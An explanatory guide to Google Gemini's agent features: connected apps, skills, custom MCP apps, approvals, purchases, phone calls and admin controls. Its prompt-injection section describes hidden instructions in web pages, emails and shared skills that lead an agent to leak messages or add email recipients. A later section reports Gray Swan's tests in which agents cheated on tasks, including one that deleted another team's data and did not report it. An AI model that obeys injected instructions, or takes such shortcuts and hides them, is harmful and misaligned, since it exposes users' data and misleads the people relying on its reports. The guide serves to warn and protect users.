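Google's own apps use the account the user is already signed in to, and Google connects some of them automatically. For an outside service, the user normally signs in and agrees to let Google use the account. Zapier's *Gemini connected apps* calls this authenticated access, meaning that the service can identify whose account Gemini is using.

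Connecting an app can grant broader permission than the user needs for a task. Google Workspace is a single connection that covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep and Google Tasks, so a person who connects it to get help with appointments also connects their email.

According to Google, the agent can use this connection to read the user's schedule in Calendar, answer invitations, and create, move or cancel events. It can also search and summarize Gmail messages, write drafts, reply and forward. Since July 14 it has also been able to edit shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations, where a mistake could affect colleagues as well as the user. Google designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes data.

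Once an app is connected, the user can make a request in ordinary words, and Gemini chooses which app to use. The user can also specify the app by typing @ and its name. Gemini then sends the app the information needed for the request, and the app returns an answer or carries out the action. For Workspace, Google advises users to describe a document with keywords rather than paste its web address. It also suggests checking the sources listed under the answer.

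The outside service handles the data it receives under its own privacy policy, so people have to trust that service as well as Google. PPC Land reported that Granola, which summarizes meetings, joined Gemini's list of connected apps 12 days after a lawsuit accused Granola of secret recording. The lawsuit doesn't prove the accusation, but it is a good reason to read about an app before connecting it to work meetings.

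Gemini uses public information from Google Search, Flights, Hotels, Maps and YouTube whether or not any apps are connected.

### Planning a dinner

The following example is invented and shows what should happen if everything works. Maya, the traveler from the previous section, is back in New York and wants to take three friends to dinner next week. She has connected Google Workspace and OpenTable and has a skill called "dinner-plans". Its instructions are to find restaurants with vegetarian main courses and schedule dinner for 7:00 or later, at least 45 minutes after her last meeting. They also require Gemini to offer three choices and wait for her to pick one before it books anything.

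Maya types "/dinner-plans Find a table for four near Union Square on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday".

1. Gemini reads the skill and checks her calendar. Her last meeting on Tuesday ends at 6:30, she has theater tickets on Wednesday, and she is free from 5:00 on Thursday.
2. It applies the skill's rules. Dinner can start at 7:15 on Tuesday or 7:00 on Thursday.
3. It asks OpenTable for tables for four at those times and offers Maya three restaurants.
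4. Maya chooses one for Thursday at 7:30, and Gemini reserves it through OpenTable.
5. If Maya asks, Gemini adds the dinner to her calendar.

OpenTable needs the date, time, party size and probably Maya's name, but not information about her theater tickets. The skill doesn't connect apps itself, so the plan works only because Maya has already connected both.

The result depends on the information in those apps. Gemini can't avoid a dentist's appointment on Thursday that Maya never put in her calendar. The restaurant's details may not show whether its vegetarian dishes are main courses, so she should look at the menu before choosing. The calendar entry is separate from the reservation, so if she later moves the dinner to 8:00 in OpenTable, she should check that her calendar has the new time.

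### Custom apps

Users can also connect services that are not on Google's list if those services support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link AI systems to outside software. The company that runs the service sets up a server that offers certain actions, such as looking up an invoice. The AI system reads descriptions of those actions, picks one and sends a request, and the server returns the result.

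MarginEdge, whose software keeps track of business invoices, has published instructions for its customers. In the summer version of Gemini, they worked like this:

1. The user opens the connected apps page, finds the section for custom apps and pastes in the address of MarginEdge's server.
2. Google shows a warning, and the user ticks a box to accept the security and privacy risks.
3. The user signs in on MarginEdge's own page and agrees to let Google use the account.
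4. Back in Gemini, the user gives the app a name and connects it.

The user can then ask which invoices arrived in the past seven days. MarginEdge recommends using its name in the first few requests, which helps Gemini choose the right tool. The warning in the second step matters because anyone can run an MCP server, so a user should add only an address from a company they trust.

Google restricted custom apps heavily at first. In July, according to Plushcap's *Gemini Web MCP Setup*, users needed a personal account and had to be at least 18, located in the United States and using English. Users could add the apps only on the web and use them only in Spark. In early August they also needed an AI Pro or Ultra subscription.

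Some of these limits may have gone, but the evidence is thin. In August the title of Google's help article on custom apps referred to Spark in the web app, and by November 25 Google had changed it to "Connect & manage custom apps for Gemini Apps". This could mean that custom apps now work in ordinary chats, or it could be just a renaming, since Google was also removing "Spark" from its other help titles. Custom apps work with the agent on personal accounts, but it is unclear whether free users of Tasks can add them. In late October they were still unavailable on work accounts.

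### Disconnecting, switching off and personalizing

Gemini has separate controls for disconnecting an app, switching off a skill and switching off personalization, which are easy to confuse. Personalization lets Gemini use information from connected apps to tailor its answers. If a user asks for a recipe, Gemini might suggest a vegetarian one because of an email in their inbox. According to 9to5Google, the web app has a switch for this labeled "Personalize chat when helpful".

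The table shows what each control would do to Maya's dinner plans.

| Control | What stops | What still works | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting OpenTable | Gemini can't use her OpenTable connection | The skill and her calendar | Old chats, reservations and OpenTable's own records |
| Switching off "dinner-plans" | Gemini no longer follows her dinner rules | Both apps | The skill's instructions and files |
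| Switching off personalization | Gemini no longer uses her apps to tailor answers | The skill, and probably direct requests to her apps | Old chats, and the connections themselves |

If Maya wants Gemini to stop reading her email, she has to disconnect Google Workspace. If she only switches off a skill that uses Gmail, Gemini can still search Gmail when she asks a question. But disconnecting Workspace also removes Gemini's access to her calendar, so she would have to type in her free evenings herself.

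None of the three controls works retroactively. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, disconnecting an app or deleting something in it doesn't remove what Gemini has already saved. If Maya asks for a summary of a private email and then deletes the email, the summary stays in her chat until she deletes it separately from her Gemini activity. OpenTable controls any data it has received, and a reservation stands until she cancels it.

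For personal accounts, turning off Keep Activity stops Google from using future chats to improve its AI, but it also makes connected apps unavailable on the web and on iPhones. On Android, Gemini can still make calls, send messages and control the phone with the setting off.

### What an administrator can block

Work accounts can connect to fewer apps than personal accounts. Digital Matters' table lists nearly all the outside apps, including Instacart, Canva and Airtable, as available only on personal accounts. On a work account, the Customize menu is mainly useful for skills and Google's own apps.

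Administrators can use the "Allow access to other Google apps" setting to decide whether Gemini may use those apps. They can apply it to the whole organization, a department or a chosen group. A hospital, for instance, could let its communications staff use Gemini with Gmail and Drive but block this for everyone who handles patient records. Administrators can review outside connections in the same part of the Admin console, under "Generative AI" and then "Gemini app".

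An organization can block skills in Workspace Studio, but to block them in the Gemini app, it would probably have to switch off the whole app. Digital Matters reported in October that Google had told administrators it has no setting for skills in the app.

Gemini in the Workspace apps has a separate set of connections to outside services. On September 15, Google (2026) announced that people could use Gemini beside a document or in Google Chat to get information from seven business services, including Salesforce, HubSpot, Asana and QuickBooks. These connections also use MCP, but Google chose the services, so employees don't paste in server addresses.

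Google switched these third-party connections on by default. The controls for them are under "Gemini for Workspace" and then "Third-Party Connectors", so an administrator who has checked only the Gemini app's settings could miss them. Administrators can allow some services and block others. For example, a company could keep Salesforce for its sales team and switch off QuickBooks for everyone outside the accounts department.

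## Approvals, purchases, phone calls and security

Connected apps let Gemini act in a user's accounts, and approvals limit how much it does there alone. According to the help page that Google wrote when the agent was still called Spark, Gemini should ask before:

- sending emails or other messages
- changing the user's data
- buying something
- submitting a form on a website
- signing in to a website with the user's Google account

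Gemini should also show its planned edits before it changes a shared document. It may pause when a website requires a password or card details, so that the user can take over the browser and type them.

Google promises these approvals only for "certain actions". The one exception it names is Google Tasks, the to-do app, where Gemini can change many private items without asking. Someone who tells Gemini to clear out old reminders could lose some that still matter. It is safer to ask for a list before requesting the deletion.

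The listed actions don't include reading, so once a user has connected Workspace, Gemini can presumably search the inbox and open files without a new approval each time. It may also pass contact details, files and preferences to the websites it uses for a job, which is another reason to read the plan before approving a browsing task.

### Schedules that run while the user is away

Google warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, they "may not be able to stop" an unintended action. Users should be able to catch a wrong email or purchase when Gemini asks for approval, but not a mistake in something Gemini can do without asking. For example, a user might schedule a clean-up of their reminders every Sunday night and tell Gemini to delete any that are out of date. Gemini might then delete a reminder to renew a passport because the reminder's date has passed. If the user were watching,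 they could press Stop. If they were offline, they wouldn't find out until Monday or until they next needed the passport.

Sharing information is harder to undo than setting a reminder. If Gemini gives a phone number to a booking site overnight, the user can't take it back.

Approvals also cause delays when nobody is there to give them. If Gemini finds the last cheap seat on a flight at 3 a.m. and has to wait for permission, someone else may buy it before the user wakes up.

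Google advises people not to schedule tasks that use sensitive information or take sensitive actions. They can still schedule many useful tasks, such as news digests and morning briefings. For email, scheduling Gemini only to write drafts is safer than scheduling it to send replies. This adds little work for the user, since Gemini should ask before sending each reply anyway.

### Buying something

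Since November 17, Google has been introducing purchases through Google Pay for adults in the United States who use Tasks in English with a personal account. Suppose Maya, the traveler from the earlier examples, wants a suitcase for no more than $150. The release note that Releasebot copied describes a purchase like this:

1. Maya names the suitcase and her maximum price when she starts the task.
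2. Gemini watches for the suitcase to come back into stock or fall in price.
3. When it finds the suitcase within her budget, it prepares the checkout and sends her an itemized summary.
4. Maya approves the purchase with one tap and then confirms it on her device.
5. Gemini pays with a virtual card number that works only once.

The receipt and tracking information then appear in Google Wallet, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026). Rijo reported that Google released Wallet for iPhones in the United States on the same day, so iPhone users can see their receipts there too, but they can't use Wallet for tap-to-pay in shops.

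The single-use number keeps Maya's real card number from the shop and is useless to criminals who later steal the shop's records. Maya still earns her card's points or cashback and keeps any purchase protection. These payments use a system called the Agent Payments Protocol. Google is working with American Express, Mastercard and Visa to secure them with digital tokens, which stand in for card numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). The system works only with supported cards.

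A spending cap limits the price but doesn't ensure that Gemini picks the right product. A $90 suitcase that is too big for the overhead locker is well within Maya's budget. Gemini can reduce this risk by asking questions. In an example from Google's Josh Woodward, it asked what wattage and color of USB-C charger to buy, and found a $10 discount code. The summary is the last check before the purchase, so Maya should read the size, quantity, seller and delivery date as well as the total. Google doesn't say in the release note whether the cap includes tax and delivery, or whether Gemini will help with a return.

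Waiting for her approval could cost Maya a scarce item, but for most shopping that is a small price for preventing orders nobody wanted.

### Phoning a garage

Gemini can phone businesses for users in the United States, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. The most detailed example comes from Google's Woodward. When the check engine light came on in the family's 2019 Honda Odyssey, Woodward asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early appointment for Friday. According to Newsroom America's summary, Gemini found the dealerships on Google Maps, called both at once and waited on hold. It then booked a time and added it to Woodward's calendar. This took under five minutes.

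Before Gemini makes a phone call, it shows the user a plan to approve. It can wait to call until a business opens, and it can repeat a call regularly, for example to ask whether a certain tire is back in stock. When someone answers, Gemini tells them that it is an AI assistant. After the call, the user gets a short summary and a full transcript in the chat.

The user approves the plan before the call, but Gemini makes the appointment during it. Suppose a dealership offers Friday at 8:00 and mentions a $180 inspection fee. Gemini might accept the time without knowing the user would refuse the fee. In the same release note, Google says Gemini pauses for confirmation before major actions such as booking, but doesn't explain how this works while a receptionist is waiting on the line. It is safer to include any firm limit on price or time in the plan.

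It also makes sense to read the transcript after an important call, because a summary might give the right time but leave out the fee. When Gemini calls two dealerships at once, both may offer a slot, and the transcripts will show whether it accepted only one.

Gemini won't give out payment details or sensitive account information by phone. This sensible protection probably makes it harder for Gemini to negotiate bills, which is one of its advertised uses. A phone company normally identifies a customer before discussing their account, so Gemini may learn only what the company offers to everyone.

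### Sending tasks by text or email

People in the United States can also start a task by texting Gemini from Google Messages or iMessage, once they have verified a US phone number with an eligible carrier. Steele found this setup under Settings, then Channels, in the Gemini app. A parent could send a photo of a school flyer and ask Gemini to put the dates in a calendar. If plans change while Gemini is working, a reply such as "make it Thursday" changes the task without restarting it.

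Verification links a phone number to an account, but it can't show who is holding the phone. Someone who picks up an unlocked phone might be able to start a task and perhaps approve it, so a screen lock is important.

Users can hand over a task by forwarding an email to Gemini's address from Gmail, Apple Mail or Outlook. Google suggests this for jobs such as sorting out medical bills and tracking insurance renewals. Gemini replies only to the user, not to others on the original email, and includes a link for reviewing and confirming the results.

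Google's release note describes a phone check for texting but no equivalent for verifying the sender of an email. Gemini presumably matches the sender's address to an account, and email services can detect many forged addresses. Sending the results to the user for review should also limit the harm from a forged request. But a criminal could imitate Gemini's replies, so a person who gets one about a task they don't recognize should look for the task in the Gemini app instead of clicking a link in the email.

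### Prompt injection

A forwarded email also brings another person's words into a task, and those words could include instructions meant for Gemini, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's request and the material for the job as text, and it can't always tell which instructions come from the user. An attacker can therefore put instructions in something the agent is likely to read and sometimes hide them from people. Google says these instructions could appear in websites, emails, documents, .md files and multimedia.

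The harm that hidden instructions can cause depends on what the agent can access. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot to summarize a page of hotel reviews that contains hidden instructions. If the chatbot has no access to her accounts, the worst result is probably a misleading summary. An agent that can read her email and use her hotel account could reveal private messages or change a booking in her name.

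Google's examples of harm include posting private information on a public website and sending a user's emails to an outside service. An agent could also run a command that installs harmful software. Because the remote computer keeps files between sessions, the software could keep leaking information after the task ends. Google therefore suggests deleting the saved browser data and code files.

Users can also limit potential damage before a task begins. When the agent works in the user's own Chrome browser, it can reach every site where the user is signed in, so it makes sense to sign out of a bank's site before sending the agent to unfamiliar websites. Disconnecting apps that the task doesn't need helps too, though each restriction reduces what the agent can do.

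### Skills from other people

A harmful skill is a more direct danger than a harmful web page because Gemini is supposed to follow skills but treat web pages as information. An attacker who gets someone to install a skill doesn't have to trick Gemini into following it. Gemini may also apply the skill many times, including when the user hasn't called it by name.

A downloaded skill for writing invoices might contain 60 useful lines and an instruction to email a copy of each invoice to a stranger. Gemini should ask before it sends the email, but a user who expects to send an invoice may approve it without noticing the extra recipient.

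Shared skills can also become unsafe after someone has checked them. If the choir members share their newsletter skill, anyone with permission to edit it, or a criminal who breaks into an editor's account, could later change its instructions. Reference files from Drive are also a risk because they stay up to date, so their contents can change while the skill's text stays the same.

The best protection is to read the whole skill and its files before installing it. If it is too long to read, writing a short skill for the same job is safer, and the SkillsBench results suggest that this needn't reduce quality. A shared skill is safer if most people can only view it and just one or two can edit it.

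### Google's defenses and the user's part

In addition to approvals, Google limits Gemini's browsing to websites and actions relevant to the task, so a search for hotels shouldn't lead it to the user's bank. Google has also built safeguards to recognize and refuse some harmful requests. Users can watch Gemini's progress and take over the browser.

The limit on websites is valuable because it works even when nobody is watching, but it protects less when the harmful text is on a site relevant to the task. Gemini has to read hotel websites to compare hotels for Maya, and emails from strangers to help with her inbox.

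Google acknowledges that its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks". It calls active supervision the most important protection and, on the same page, describes the agent as experimental and in early development. In November, however, Google opened the agent to free users and promoted it as working in the background from start to finish.

Those two messages are compatible for some jobs. Gemini can research hotels while Maya is in a meeting, and she can check its list afterwards. It can also prepare a booking in the background, but she has to come back to approve the result. If she watched every step, she would save little time, especially on a job that takes the agent half an hour.

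Approvals are a reasonable compromise, but they rely on people reading them. After ten correct requests, someone may barely look at the eleventh, and a one-tap confirmation in a text message makes it easy to agree without thinking. Approvals also catch some mistakes better than others. Maya can spot the wrong hotel in a summary, but not hidden instructions on a page she never opened. Google therefore has more responsibility for preventing prompt injection than its emphasis on supervision suggests.

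### Independent tests

Most public information about AI model safety comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety company, provided an outside source by launching a public record of its own tests.

One test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking a shortcut that appears to meet the goal but defeats its purpose or crosses a line. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted 9,100 MB of data that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A similar mistake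 at home would be an agent deleting emails the user still needed while tidying an inbox.

| Google model | Runs in which it cheated | Does Tasks run on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Yes, in the free version |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Unknown |

Hydrogen's result is the most relevant to free users. The model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but more than four times as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

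Tasks won't necessarily cheat on almost one job in five, because Gray Swan tested the model, not Google's finished product with its approvals and limits on websites. The test scenarios may also offer more opportunities to cheat than a typical errand. The margins of error are wide too. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, the result is a good reason to check finished work.

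Google's models did better against prompt injection. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test, whereas attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against an Nvidia model. Faisal doesn't name the Gemini models, so it isn't clear whether Hydrogen was one of them.

Attacks can still succeed against a model with strong resistance. *FrontierBreach*, a test of agents in business work by the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, another model that may or may not run Tasks. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to draw attention to such weaknesses. Gray Swan also has business interests because it sells private tests to AI developers, but it funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

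These results suggest that a user of Tasks should worry about Gemini taking poor shortcuts at least as much as about attackers. Approvals offer limited protection against shortcuts, because an agent that skips part of a job may never reach a step that requires permission. A better precaution is to ask for something easy to check, such as a list of the emails Gemini would delete and the reason for each.

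### Businesses that refuse AI agents

Even a reliable agent can't finish a job if a business won't deal with it. Steele gives two recent cases. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from shopping on its site, and United Airlines announced a policy that restricts AI agents' access to its platform. Amazon's block targeted a competitor of Gemini, so it doesn't show how Amazon treats Google's agent. United's policy is more general and could well affect Gemini.

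Steele doesn't report either company's reasons, but some are easy to guess. Amazon earns money from advertisements and suggestions that an agent can ignore, and it has its own AI assistant to promote. An airline may worry about who is responsible when an agent books the wrong date. Both companies also have to protect their customers' accounts, and it may be hard to tell an agent with permission from a criminal's program using a stolen password.

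Local businesses have a simpler reason, which is that phone calls take staff time. Someone using Gemini can call five garages almost as easily as one, and four of them will have spent time on a customer who went elsewhere. Google lets businesses opt out of the calls at any time, but doesn't explain in its release note how they do this or whether one request stops all later calls from Gemini. Telling businesses at the start that the caller is an AI gives them a fair choice, but probably leads some to hang up.

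A shop that turns away Gemini's agent could also lose sales to one that accepts it. The Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo. Secure payments may persuade some shops to accept agents because they address the fear of fraud, but they don't replace lost advertising.

For now, users will probably have to finish some jobs themselves. If United's site blocked Gemini, Maya could still have it compare flights through Google Flights and then buy the ticket from the airline herself. She would keep most of the time saved on the search.
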